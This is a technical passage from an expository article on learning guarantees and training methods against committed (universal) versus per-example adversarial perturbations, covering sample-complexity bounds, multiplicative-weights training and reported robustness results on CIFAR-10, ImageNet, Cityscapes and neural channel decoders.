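Even where the linear bound holds, it limits only the number of examples the learner needs. The family of all linear maps includes one that turns every image black, and under that map any classifier gives all images the same label. With two balanced classes, OPT∞ is therefore at least 50%. The learner can match that risk with few examples, but this is no better than guessing at random.

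### A case where proper learners need the larger dimension

Proper learners sometimes can't avoid needing more examples as the larger dimension, vc(H∘𝒯), grows. For every k, Montasser and colleagues construct a class with vc(H) = 1 and vc(H∘𝒯) ≥ k for which any proper learner needs on the order of vc(H∘𝒯) examples.

The construction starts with 3k points, all labeled positive. Each set P of k of these points has one transformation T_P and one predictor h_P. The transformation moves all 3k points to new places that no other transformation uses. The predictor outputs "positive" everywhere except at the k places where T_P puts the members of P. No two predictors output "negative" at the same place, so vc(H) = 1 by the same argument as for the weak-spot class in the per-example setting.

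On the original points, h_P∘T_P is negative exactly on P. We can give the first k points any labels by putting the ones that should be negative in P and filling the rest of P with points from the other 2k. The composed class therefore shatters k points.

Now let the data be uniform over the 2k points outside some unknown P. The predictor h_P has a committed risk of 0, because it fails only on members of P, which never occur. A proper learner that has seen k examples must output some h_Q, and the attacker replies with T_Q, which makes h_Q fail on every point of Q that is in use. The learner cannot tell which of the unseen points are in use, and the calculation for the weak-spot class again gives an average committed risk of at least 1/4. (The published proof evaluates the learner's error under T_P, where no predictor in H makes any errors on the data. It needs T_Q, and the result then holds.)

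The construction has one transformation for each set of k points, or about 30 million transformations when k = 10. The logarithm of the number of transformations grows in proportion to k, so the log|𝒯| term in the finite bound can't be removed either.

This is a worst case, and a large vc(H∘𝒯) does not always make learning hard. If H contains only one predictor, the learner needs no data, even if vc(H∘𝒯) is infinite. Estimating that predictor's committed risk from a sample can still be impossible. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether improper learners can learn from fewer examples.

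### Augmenting the data

Computing ĥ requires searching H for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error, but most training software only minimises average error. In the realizable case, minimising average error is enough. For every example (x, y) and every T in 𝒯, the learner adds T(x) with the label y to the training set, then runs ERM once on the result. Practitioners call this data augmentation. Some predictor in H labels every copy correctly, so ERM returns one that does too, and its worst-case training error is 0.

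With 10,000 examples and 1,000 transformations, the enlarged set contains 10 million copies. Boosting replaces a single ERM run on all of them with on the order of log(m|𝒯|) runs, each on a number of examples proportional to d.

In the agnostic case, augmentation can fail because ERM minimises the average error over the transformations, while the attacker uses the worst one. Suppose there are ten transformations and two predictors. The first predictor has an error rate of 0% under nine of the transformations and 50% under the tenth. The second has an error rate of 10% under all ten. Their average error rates are 5% and 10%, so ERM selects the first, whose committed risk is 50%, although OPT∞ is 10%.

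The earlier bound on a sum of risks limits how badly augmentation can fail. A predictor's worst error over the transformations is at most |𝒯| times its average error, and the lowest average error is at most the lowest worst-case error. Augmentation minimizes the average error, so its worst-case error on the training set is at most |𝒯| times the best possible. This bound is 0 if the best worst-case error is 0, but with ten transformations and a best value of 10% it is 100%, which every predictor satisfies.

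### Playing a game with weighted transformations

Montasser and colleagues solve the agnostic case by running ERM repeatedly and changing how much each transformation counts. The procedure is a game in which one player uses ERM to pick predictors and the other uses a method called multiplicative weights to pick transformations.

1. Give all transformations in 𝒯 the same weight.
2. Draw a training set by repeatedly picking a transformation at random according to the weights, picking a training example uniformly, and applying the one to the other. Run ERM on this set to get a predictor h_r.
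3. Measure the error of h_r on the original sample under every transformation. Multiply each weight by exp(−η(1 − error)) and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for R = 8 ln|𝒯|/ε² rounds, and output the collection of predictors h_1, …, h_R.

After rescaling, transformations that caused more errors have more weight. The step size η is √(8 ln|𝒯|/R), which equals ε for this R. With ε = 0.1, a transformation with an error rate of 49% gains about 5% in weight per round relative to one with an error rate of 1%. After 100 rounds at the same error rates, its weight would be about 120 times the other's.

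A standard theorem about multiplicative weights guarantees that, averaged over the rounds, the error under the single worst transformation exceeds the error under the changing mixture by at most ε/4. In each round, ERM gets within ε/4 of the best predictor for the current mixture. That predictor's error on the mixture is at most the best worst-case error, because an average never exceeds a maximum. The worst-case training error, averaged over the predictors, is therefore within ε/2 of the best value. Moving from the sample to the true distribution adds at most ε/4 in each direction, which gives a final bound of OPT∞ + ε.

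For 1,000 transformations and ε = 0.1, R is 8 × 6.91/0.01, or about 5,500 rounds. A million transformations would only double this, but halving ε would quadruple it. Each round runs ERM once, and thousands of runs are feasible for a small linear model but not for a large network. Step 3 also applies every transformation to every example, so 1,000 transformations and 10,000 examples require 10 million predictions per round.

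The family has to be finite because the number of rounds depends on |𝒯| and, more basically, because ERM can fail on an infinite family. Suppose the only input is the number 5, with a negative label, and the attacker can add any positive whole number. If H contains the cut-off rules and the rule that labels everything "negative", then OPT∞ is 0. But ERM is run on only finitely many shifted copies, so it may return a cut-off just above the largest of them, and a larger shift then causes an error every time. Montasser and colleagues present this argument informally and leave the search for conditions that make infinite families manageable to later work.

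### The output is a randomised predictor

The guarantee of OPT∞ + ε applies to a predictor that picks one of h_1, …, h_R at random for each input. It holds against an attacker who knows all of h_1, …, h_R, provided the attacker commits to T without knowing which one will be picked for each input. The min-max rule ĥ outputs a single member of H, so the randomness comes from using only ERM.

A defender who picks one predictor at random and uses it for every input can have a much higher worst-case error rate than one who picks again for each input. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example that carries over to transformations. There are k points, all labeled positive, and predictor h_i is wrong only at the i-th point. Transformation T_i sends every input to the i-th point. Picking uniformly at random for each input gives an error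 rate of 1/k under every transformation, but each h_i is always wrong under T_i.

A majority vote over the predictors is deterministic and safer. As with bagging, a vote at most doubles the error of a random pick, so its committed risk is at most 2(OPT∞ + ε). With OPT∞ at 5% and ε at 1%, the bound is 12% for the vote and 6% for a random pick. The vote can do much better than its bound, and in the example with k points it makes no errors for k ≥ 3. It can also nearly double the error of a random pick. If slightly more than half of the predictors are wrong on the same 20% of inputs, and all are right elsewhere, a random pick errs on about 10% of inputs and the vote errs on 20%.

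Larsen and colleagues studied when a deterministic predictor can avoid this doubling for k arbitrary distributions. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find such a predictor in general, even if ERM is easy and the learner knows the distributions. Their hard cases give the same input different labels under different distributions. They have an efficient method for cases where the input space is finite and each input's label follows the same probabilities under every distribution. Roughly, the method picks a predictor at random once for each possible input and always uses that predictor's answer for that input. Errors then average out over many inputs, and the method separately handles inputs common enough to upset the average. Committed attacks meet the condition on labels if a fixed rule determines the true label of every input and no transformation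 changes that label.

### One hopeless transformation

OPT∞ is a poor target if one transformation defeats every predictor in H. Montasser and colleagues illustrate this with three predictors and three transformations.

| Predictor | Error under T₁ | Error under T₂ | Error under T₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| h₂ | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| h₃ | 49% | 49% | 49% |

OPT∞ is 49%, and all three predictors achieve it. A learner that minimises the worst-case error may therefore return h₃, which is nearly useless under every transformation, and still satisfy its guarantee.

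One remedy is to seek low error under as many transformations as possible. The learner chooses a tolerance ε and picks the predictor whose training error is at most ε under the largest number of transformations. Suppose some predictor in H has a true error of at most ε/3 under k transformations. Then, given on the order of (vc(H∘𝒯)·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, the learner's predictor has a true error of at most 3ε under at least k transformations. For ε = 3%, h₁ has a true error of at most 1% under two transformations, so the learner is guaranteed a true error of at most 9% under at least two, which only h₁ achieves. The learner can also weight the transformations, for instance by how common each type of scanner is.

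This remedy suits natural changes better than attacks. Suppose one predictor has an error rate of 1% under nine transformations and 100% under a tenth, while another has 5% under all ten. With a tolerance of 3%, the rule picks the first predictor, and an attacker then uses the tenth transformation. This problem doesn't arise in the table, because every predictor has an error rate of at least 49% under T₃.

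The other remedy is worst-case regret, which Agarwal and Zhang introduced in 2022 for problems where some distributions are noisier than others. Let OPT_T be the lowest error that any predictor in H achieves under T, which a defender could reach by learning T before training. The regret of h under T is its error minus OPT_T, and the learner minimises the largest regret over all T. In the table, the learner picks h₁, which has a regret of 0 under every transformation, while h₂ and h₃ each have a regret of 48 percentage points under at least one.

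The number of examples is again of order (vc(H∘𝒯) + log(1/δ))/ε². The game also works with regret in place of error, after one extra ERM run per transformation to estimate OPT_T. With 1,000 transformations and ε = 0.1, the total is about 6,500 ERM runs.

Minimising regret can raise the committed risk. Suppose the lowest achievable errors are 0% under T₁ and 40% under T₂. A predictor with errors of 5% and 45% has a largest regret of 5 points, and one with errors of 20% and 40% has a largest regret of 20 points. Minimising regret selects the first, although an attacker can make it fail on 45% of inputs, compared with 40% for the second. A developer who trains for low regret should still report R_com when making a claim about an attacker.

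### Comparison with unrelated distributions

Each transformation turns the data distribution D into a new one, so a family of k transformations gives k distributions on which one predictor must do well. Multi-distribution learning is the same problem for k distributions with no known relation between them, and the learner can draw examples from each.

In July 2023, Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao asked in *Open Problem* how many examples this takes in the agnostic case. The best lower bound at the time was of order (d + k ln k)/ε². That December, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* lowered the upper bound to about (d + k)/ε². *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) reports that this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and that the realizable rate is (d + k)/ε.

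With k known transformations, the min-max rule needs only about (d + log k)/ε² examples. For d = 10, k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,700 examples instead of 101,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The difference is even larger for proper learners that output a single predictor. Larsen and colleagues cite a lower bound of order dk/ε² for such learners on unrelated distributions, which is a million examples here. ĥ is also proper, but it needs only about 1,700.

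The learner needs fewer labelled scans because it can reuse them. If it knows the transformations, it can turn one labelled scan into 1,000 altered scans without further labelling. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 530 labelled scans are enough to estimate a fixed predictor's error under all 1,000 transformations to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With unrelated distributions, the same method would need 530 scans from each, or 530,000 in total.

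This checking can require more examples than the learning itself. Hanashiro and colleagues consider the case where labels are wrong 25% of the time and the same rule in H is best for every distribution. Learning on one distribution then takes on the order of d/ε examples. They prove that k distributions need at least on the order of d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε) examples, even if the learner may output a different predictor for each. The second term comes from checking, separately on each distribution, whether a predictor is within ε of the best.

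Montasser and colleagues attribute their lower number to the extra information and do not claim an improvement on multi-distribution learning. The rate that applies depends on what the developer knows. A hospital that can describe exactly how each scanner alters an image can simulate all the scanners from one set of scans. If it has scans from 1,000 machines but no such description, it has to collect labelled examples from each machine.

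### A small experiment with permuted bits

In the only experiment in the 2024 paper, Montasser and colleagues train a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on strings of +1s and −1s. One task is to predict parity, the product of 18 bits, from 7,000 training examples. The other uses 21 bits split into three groups of seven, and the label is the majority of the three groups' products, with 5,000 training examples. The transformations are permutations of the bits that leave the correct label unchanged. The paper compares ordinary training with a variant that replaces each correctly classified example with a random permutation of itself. It plots accuracy on 1,000 test examples over time, averaged over five runs.

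The experiment tests very little of the theory, because no attack could have made the test harder. All bit strings are equally likely, so permuting the bits leaves the distribution unchanged and, as the paper notes, the committed risk of any predictor equals its ordinary risk. An improvement in test accuracy would still show that the permutations help the network learn the function.

The variant also differs from the min-max rule in that it gives each example its own random permutation, rather than using the single transformation that does the most harm to the whole sample. Parity is an unusually favourable task for the variant, because two strings with the same number of −1s are permutations of each other. The 262,144 possible strings of 18 bits therefore fall into 19 groups, and a random sample of 7,000 will include members of all but the rarest.

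## What a guarantee in one model implies in the other

If a predictor's per-example risk is at most 12%, its committed risk is at most 12% for every family 𝒯 that stays inside U. A proof that covers all changes of up to 8 units per pixel therefore covers every universal perturbation of that size, including those nobody has found yet. In the other direction, the earlier bound limits per-example risk to k times the committed risk, where k is the number of transformations, but only for an attacker who picks from the same list. Testing a classifier on scans darkened by 10 units and scans brightened by 10 units does not, in general, guarantee anything about scans darkened by 5.

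Successful attacks transfer in the opposite direction from guarantees. If a universal perturbation causes errors on 30% of inputs, R_point is at least 30%. But if an attacker who picks from k transformations for each input succeeds on 30% of inputs, we can conclude only that some single transformation causes errors on at least 30%/k of all inputs.

These rules apply to a predictor we already have. A learning guarantee also includes a benchmark, the lowest risk that any predictor in H achieves, which changes with the definition of risk. The rules for transferring learning guarantees therefore depend on whether the benchmark is zero.

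### When some predictor in H is perfect

Montasser and colleagues left open whether improper learners can avoid needing more examples as vc(H∘𝒯) grows. In the realizable case, they can. None of the cited papers states this conclusion, but the original argument below needs only one of their theorems and two inequalities.

1. Let 𝒯 be countable, and let h* be a predictor in H that makes no errors under any T in 𝒯. Let U(x) contain T(x) for every T in 𝒯, and nothing else.
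2. R_point(h*) is at most the sum of the error rates of h* under the separate transformations. Every term is 0, so R_point(h*) = 0, and the problem is also realizable for a per-example attacker.
3. The bagging theorems of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri hold for every U. They provide an improper predictor ĥ whose per-example risk is at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/m.
4. R_com(ĥ) is at most R_point(ĥ), so on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to bring the committed risk down to ε.

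The dimension of H∘𝒯 does not appear in this bound and may be infinite. No bound that holds for all families can be better by more than a constant factor, because the problem is ordinary learning when a family's only member leaves inputs unchanged.

The proof needs a countable family for step 2, which can fail when the family is uncountable and the inputs are continuous, as in the earlier example with a separate transformation for each point of [0, 1]. For digital data, step 2 holds for any family, because there are only countably many digital files and a predictor with a committed risk of 0 is right about every file that has positive probability, whichever T the attacker uses.

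It also matters that H contains a perfect predictor, h*, and not just predictors with committed risks closer and closer to 0. Suppose that for every n, H contains a predictor h_n that fails under T_1 on the first 1/n of the inputs, under T_2 on the next 1/n, and so on up to T_n. Each h_n has a committed risk of 1/n and a per-example risk of 1. If these are the only predictors in H, OPT∞ is 0 but the lowest per-example risk is 1. This can't happen with a finite family T_1, …, T_k, because the lowest per-example risk is then at most k·OPT∞.

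For a finite family, RERM on a realizable sample is the same as ERM on the sample augmented with every altered copy of its examples, because a predictor that makes no errors on those copies has no robust errors on the sample. The bagging learner therefore needs only augmentation and ERM, though it runs ERM many times.

### The 3k-point construction again

The class that defeats proper learners is a good test of this result, because it has d = 1 while vc(H∘𝒯) is at least k for a k of our choice. (In this construction, k is the number of vulnerable points per predictor.)

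As with the weak-spot class, the predictor that always answers "positive" is perfect but does not belong to H. A majority vote over any three different members of H produces it without any data. Bagging's guarantee does not depend on k, even though bagging does not use this shortcut. With k = 1,000 and 1,000 training examples, a proper learner has an average committed risk of at least 25% on some distribution, while the bagged vote's average risk is at most about 6%, by the 60d/m bound from the earlier counting proof. When k and the number of examples are both one million, the proper learner's risk can still be 25%, but the bound for the vote falls to 0.006%.

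A proper learner needs the extra examples only because the attacker sees the trained predictor. Suppose instead that T is chosen without regard to the training sample, as when a hospital buys a particular scanner. After one run of ERM on the augmented data, the predictor is correct on every T(x_i) in the sample. For this one T, the class of functions h∘T has VC dimension at most d, so classical theory bounds the predictor's error under T by order d/m, times a logarithmic factor. The bound holds with high probability for each T separately, but it need not hold for all T at once. An attacker who picks T after training can exploit this. In the construction, a transformation fixed in advance harms the learner's predictor only if it happens to be the one that matches that predictor.

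### Why the argument fails when no predictor is perfect

In the agnostic setting, the bagging learners guarantee that R_point(ĥ) is at most R* + ε, where R* is the lowest per-example risk in H. R_com(ĥ) is therefore also at most R* + ε. But a learner in the committed model should achieve a risk close to OPT∞, and R* can be k times as large as OPT∞.

In the earlier example with 100 equally likely inputs, T_i damages input i and leaves the others alone. Suppose half the inputs are positive and half are negative, and H contains two predictors. The first classifies every clean input correctly and every damaged one incorrectly, and the second always predicts "positive".

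| Predictor | Committed risk | Per-example risk |
|---|---|---|
| Right unless the input is damaged | 1% | 100% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% |

OPT∞ is 1% and R* is 50%. RERM picks the constant predictor on any sample that contains a positive example, so nearly all the bagged voters are constant. With enough examples, the agnostic learners in both 2026 papers would give every input the same answer. That constant predictor meets their guarantee exactly, but its committed risk is 50 times OPT∞. The min-max rule for committed attackers would pick the first predictor.

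The fixed map φ in Montasser's proof helps explain the difference. It is a splice, because it may use a different member of 𝒯 for each x. A predictor with zero risk under each of countably many transformations also has zero risk under every splice of them. But a small positive risk can grow under splicing, as in the example, where the first predictor's risk rises from 1% to 100%.

The per-example guarantee is still useful if OPT∞ is far below 1/k. With three transformations and an OPT∞ of 1%, it bounds the committed risk by 3% + ε. But the min-max rule's dimension term is only about log k larger than d, so avoiding it saves few examples when there are three transformations.

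### Can another improper learner do better?

The bagging learners fail here because they are designed to match the wrong benchmark, so a different improper learner might still match OPT∞ with order d/ε² examples. No paper since 2024 appears to give such a learner for general families.

The problem is easy when the attacker may leave inputs unchanged and we can always recover x from T(x). We can then run ERM on clean data and undo the transformation before classifying each new input. The error rate is the same under every T and is at most OPT∞ + ε after on the order of d/ε² examples. A hospital could do this if each file's header names the scanner that produced it and the scanner's effect is reversible, but it would not work against someone who edits the header. Without the header, a scan with a spot of brightness 45 and surroundings of brightness 20 could be a darkened (55, 30) or a brightened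 (35, 10).

A result on a related problem suggests that there is no general solution. In multi-group learning, one predictor must do nearly as well on every group in a large collection as the best member of H for that group. In *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, Okoroafor (2026) proves that this takes at least on the order of (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and of H. The bound applies to every learner, including improper and randomised ones with unlimited computing power. It holds when the collection includes the whole population and the complement of every group, and H contains some predictor and its exact opposite. The analogy with committed attacks is loose, because multi-group learning allows a different best predictor for each group, while OPT∞ refers to one predictor for all transformations.

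A small example, again an original derivation, shows that the same thing happens with committed attacks. A machine has k sensors, each of which gives a positive or negative reading. The readings independently match the true label 60% of the time, except for those of sensor j, which is miswired and matches only 40% of the time. The attacker switches off all sensors but one, and the classifier can see which one is left. H contains k predictors, and the i-th predictor inverts the reading of sensor i and uses all other readings unchanged. No two predictors invert the same sensor, so d = 1.

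Inverting sensor j gives an error rate of 40% whichever sensor the attacker leaves on, so OPT∞ is 40%. Following sensor j gives 60% when the attacker leaves that sensor on. Inverting a healthy sensor also gives 60%, and a constant answer gives 50%. Any learner whose error rate is less than 10 percentage points above OPT∞ has therefore identified sensor j, even if its output is not in H.

Identifying j takes more data as k grows, because after a few examples some healthy sensors will have been wrong as often as the miswired one. Fano's inequality, a standard bound on identifying one of many possibilities from noisy data, implies that even a 50% chance of success requires at least 18 examples for 1,000 sensors and 39 for a million. If the gap between the sensors' reliability and 50% shrinks in proportion to ε, the requirement grows to order log(k)/ε². This matches the number of examples the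 min-max rule needs, up to a constant factor, so no improper learner can remove the log k term for every family.

Voting does not help here because the unusual answer is the correct one, and a vote over H would treat sensor j as healthy. It worked in the 3k-point construction because each predictor's unusual answers were its errors, which the other predictors corrected. If the healthy sensors were always right and the miswired one always wrong, the problem would be realizable and a single example would reveal j, consistent with the bound of order d/ε.

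### How many examples each attacker requires

The table compares the rates for k known transformations, where the per-example attacker may pick any of the k for each input. It omits constants, the dependence on δ and further logarithmic factors. The last column evaluates each expression at d = 10, k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. These values are useful only for comparing the rows.

| Attacker | Setting | Learner | Examples | Competes with | Value |
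|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | realizable | proper | (d + log k)/ε | 0 | 170 |
| Committed | realizable | improper | d/ε | 0 | 100 |
| Per-example | realizable | proper | d·log(k)/ε | 0 | 690 |
| Per-example | realizable | improper | d/ε | 0 | 100 |
| Committed | agnostic | proper | (d + log k)/ε² | OPT∞ | 1,700 |
| Committed | agnostic | improper | (d + log k)/ε² | OPT∞ | 1,700 |
| Per-example | agnostic | proper | d·log(k)/ε² | R*, up to k·OPT∞ | 6,900 |
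| Per-example | agnostic | improper | d/ε² | R*, up to k·OPT∞ | 1,000 |

The rates for an improper learner against a committed attacker come from the two derivations above, and nobody has reviewed either. The agnostic rate for a proper learner against a per-example attacker follows from the earlier upper bound of order d·log k on the number of examples that robust losses can shatter.

The committed attacker can do less harm, but it is not always easier to learn against. The table shows that proper learners need fewer examples against it. In the realizable case, improper learners need the same number against either attacker, because a perfect predictor for one is perfect for the other. In the agnostic case, improper learners need more examples against the committed attacker, because the per-example learner has an easier target. With 1,000 sensors, for example, some sensor is nearly always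 misleading, so every predictor in H has a per-example risk of almost 100%, and a learner can match that without any data.

In the realizable case with a finite list, a proper learner can use the same predictor against both attackers, since ERM on augmented data is also RERM. The bounds for this predictor are about 170 examples against the committed attacker (first row) and 690 against the per-example attacker (third row). Deriving the per-example guarantee from the committed one would give a much larger bound. To get R_point below 10% using the factor k, we would need a committed risk of 0.01%, which would raise the first row's bound to about 170,000 examples.

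## Training and testing a model against each attacker

Training and testing a deep network both involve searching for the worst perturbation by following the gradient of the loss. This search may miss the worst perturbation, whereas the learning guarantees assume an exact search. Training alternates the search with updates to the weights. The methods for the two attackers differ mainly in how many images a single perturbation has to work on.

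### A new perturbation for every image

Mummadi and colleagues run per-example adversarial training as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images and give each one a random perturbation within the limit ε on each pixel.
2. Calculate how the loss on each altered image responds to a small change in each pixel. Move every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, then cut back any change larger than ε.
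3. Repeat step 2 a few times. This search is projected gradient descent, or PGD.
4. Update the weights to lower a mixture of two losses: σ times the loss on the altered images plus (1 − σ) times the loss on the clean ones.

Each repetition of step 2 takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with four repetitions takes roughly five times as much computation as ordinary training.

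At σ = 1, training minimises an estimate of R_point. This estimate is an upper bound on R_com if the search finds the worst changes. At lower values of σ, the mixture may not bound either risk. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, the ordinary, committed and per-example risks were 2.3%, 8.0% and 15.9%. With σ = 0.3, the mixture is 6.4%, below the committed risk.

### One perturbation for the whole training set

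A defender who is worried only about universal perturbations would rather minimise R_com directly. But finding a good universal perturbation requires thousands of images, and repeating the search for every batch takes too much computation.

Early defences therefore stored perturbations and reused them. Mummadi and colleagues ran a version of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' defence in which the defender computes ten universal perturbations, trains for five epochs (passes through the data) on images altered by a random one of the ten, and then computes ten new ones. A defence by Perolat and colleagues adds one perturbation per epoch and trains on a random choice from all those found so far. On CIFAR-10, these methods took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds per epoch, compared with 189 seconds for per-example training, and produced less robust networks. The networks were probably less robust because they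 learned to resist little besides the stored perturbations.

Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed at about the same time, keeps a single perturbation v and updates it alongside the weights:

1. Add v to every image in the batch.
2. Calculate how the average loss responds to the weights and to v.
3. Move the weights to lower the loss, move v to raise it, and cut v back to the limit.

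One pass through the network gives both gradients, so this method takes little more computation than ordinary training. It is meant to reduce R_com, but v is only one attack, so the loss it causes is a lower bound on the worst committed loss on the training set. Mummadi and colleagues doubt that v can adapt quickly enough as the weights change.

Choi and Farnia's analysis of fixed perturbations adds a second reason for doubt, because a network trained against a fixed v can learn to subtract it. On the three scans, if v darkens every image, training moves the cut-off to 40, where the classifier makes no errors. Brightening then causes errors on two scans, so the attacker switches v to brightening. Training moves the cut-off to 60, and darkening causes errors again. Training can keep alternating like this without settling on a cut-off that withstands both.

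### One perturbation for each group

Mummadi and colleagues' shared adversarial training changes only the search. It splits the batch into groups of s images, averages the gradients within each group, and uses the average to update one perturbation for the group. With s = 64, a batch of 128 images has two perturbations instead of 128. The search still computes a gradient for every image, so an epoch takes the same 189 seconds. Training minimises an estimate of the shared-perturbation risk R_s, which lies between R_point and R_com.

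Sharing one perturbation across images creates a problem with the usual loss, cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation fools the network on only one of two images, with losses of 10 and 0.1, while another fools it on both, with a loss of 2 each. The search selects the first because its total loss is higher, 10.1 compared with 4. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap the loss for each image at about 1.6, the value at which the network gives the correct class a probability of 20%. The totals are then 1.7 and 3.2, so the search selects the second.

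### Results from 2018

Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the size of the smallest universal perturbation they could find that caused an error rate of 75%, so a higher number means a more robust network. Size is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives some of their results at similar levels of clean accuracy.

| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest harmful universal perturbation found |
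|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | shared, s = 64 | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | per-example | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | shared, s = 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | shared, s = 32 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | per-example | 71.8% | 23.9 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | shared, s = 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |

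Per-example training already provides most of the protection against universal perturbations. Training with shared perturbations adds about 6 units of robustness on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet at similar accuracy. Even this advantage depends on the choice of ε and σ. The CIFAR-10 comparison uses the best of 36 combinations for each group size. At a clean accuracy of about 91.4%, one network trained per example and one trained with shared perturbations both have a robustness of 32.9, while another trained with shared perturbations reaches 38.1 at 91.6%.

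The largest values also fit the definition of robustness poorly. When Mummadi and colleagues added the perturbations for their most heavily trained CIFAR-10 networks to a picture of a cat, the cat was no longer visible. They concede that a person could not have classified the result, so we cannot learn anything about a network from its "error" on such an image.

Their third experiment is the only one that measures both kinds of robustness. It uses Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and the network labels every pixel. The attacker tries to make the network output the labels of one particular false scene, and succeeds when at least 95% of the pixels have those labels. Clean performance is intersection over union, a measure of the overlap between predicted and true regions.

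| Training | Clean performance | Image-specific perturbation | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49% | about 3 | 19.9 |
| Per-example, ε = 8 | about 45% | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared, s = 5, ε = 30 | about 45% | 5.9 | 111.7 |

When both methods reduce clean performance by the same amount, per-example training defends better against the per-example attacker, and shared training defends better against the committed one. The universal perturbation has to be about six times as large as the image-specific one for the network trained per example, and about 19 times as large for the network with shared training. So a good score against universal perturbations is an even poorer guide to per-example robustness when the defender has specialised in them.

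The two networks trained with different limits as well as different group sizes. Mummadi and colleagues chose the settings to match clean performance, so the comparison is fair for a defender who will accept only a fixed loss of accuracy, but it does not isolate the effect of sharing perturbations. They evaluated the universal perturbations on only 16 test images.

Every perturbation size in these tables comes from a search, and a better search could find a smaller perturbation. Choi and Farnia's later results make this a serious concern for the columns for universal perturbations.

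### An attacker trained as a single map

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, replaces the search with a second network T, which takes an image and returns an altered one. T tries to maximise

E[ loss(h(T(x)), y) − λ‖T(x) − x‖² ]

The second term penalizes the squared distance the attacker moves each image, instead of setting a fixed limit. For each batch, training improves T for several steps and then updates the classifier h once on the altered images. T can be applied to images it was not trained on, so the attacker has committed to a rule before the input arrives, but the change can still depend on the input.

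A map that could depend in any way on the image and its label would match a per-example attacker under the same penalty, but a trained T is more limited. In this design, T(x) is the sum of a rescaled copy of the image, the output of a small network, a term that moves the image along at most r fixed directions, and a constant vector w. If the two middle terms are zero and the image is not rescaled, T(x) = x + w, a universal perturbation. With r = 1, the third term moves every image along the same direction by an amount that depends on the image, much like Choi and Farnia's universal directions. As r grows and the small network becomes more flexible, T approaches the per-example attacker.

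The experiments are consistent with this. With the same small network, CIFAR-10 classifiers trained against maps with r = 16, 32 and 512 had accuracies of 47.6%, 52.4% and 58.1% under a per-example PGD attack. Classifiers trained against less flexible attackers were less robust. This evidence is indirect because the accuracies measure the classifiers, not the maps.

T probably does not take the label as input. Each increase of 1 in r adds exactly 3,072 parameters, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, which leaves none for a label. T would then be one of the weaker maps that depend on x alone.

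The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10. PGD and AutoAttack, a suite of several attacks, choose a change of length at most 0.5 for each image. The last column is the average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Corrupted images | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 81.9% | not given |
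| Per-example search with a fixed limit | 90.1% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 79.9% | 659 |
| Map as an unrestricted network | 89.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% | 77.3% | 11,051 |
| Per-example search with exchange | 91.4% | 55.3% | 54.5% | 83.2% | 3,612 |
| Map with the design above | 91.4% | 58.1% | 57.7% | 82.8% | 4,037 |

For each image in a batch, the method with exchange also tests the altered versions that the search found for the other images. This can free the search from a poor result, but the method produces altered versions only for images in the batch, while a trained map can also produce them for new images.

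Training against the map gives accuracy under AutoAttack more than 7 percentage points higher than ordinary adversarial training does, but takes about six times as much computation. The paper attributes the gain to a geometric property. If an attacker is optimal, swapping the altered versions of two images should not reduce the total squared distance moved. The design above guarantees this property, but searching separately for each image does not.

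This explanation is doubtful for CIFAR-10. If two images are more than 1 unit apart and each moves by at most 0.5, no exchange can shorten the distance. Two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values differ by 0.1 on average, on a scale of 0 to 1, are at least 5.5 units apart. The paper does report wasted distance for the per-example search, but its estimation method can overstate the waste, and the reported figure is only 0.0008. Multiplied by the λ of 30 used in training, that accounts for a loss of 0.024. The improvement in accuracy may be real, but it probably has another cause.

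The corruption results are relevant to committed risk because a corruption such as fog affects every image and isn't tailored to the classifier's weaknesses on any particular one. Ordinary per-example training lowered average accuracy on corrupted images from 81.9% to 79.9%. This does not contradict the rule that R_com is at most R_point, because fog changes an image by far more than 0.5, which puts the foggy image outside U(x). R_com for the 15 corruptions depends on the worst of them, so it can't be determined from these averages.

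### Both attackers against the same decoder

Running both attacks on one model, with the same limit, shows how far apart the risks are in practice. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) did this for decoders, which are programs that recover a digital message from a noisy radio signal. They tested two neural networks with ordinary training, ECCT and CrossMPT, on four codes and at three noise levels. The table gives the error rate, the share of messages with at least one wrong bit, for CrossMPT on one short code at the lowest noise level.

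| Change to the signal | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.002% |
| Random | 0.01% |
| Universal, gradient search | 0.16% |
| Universal, top principal component | 0.29% |
| Per-example, one gradient step | 0.59% |
| Per-example, PGD with 20 steps | 3.8% |

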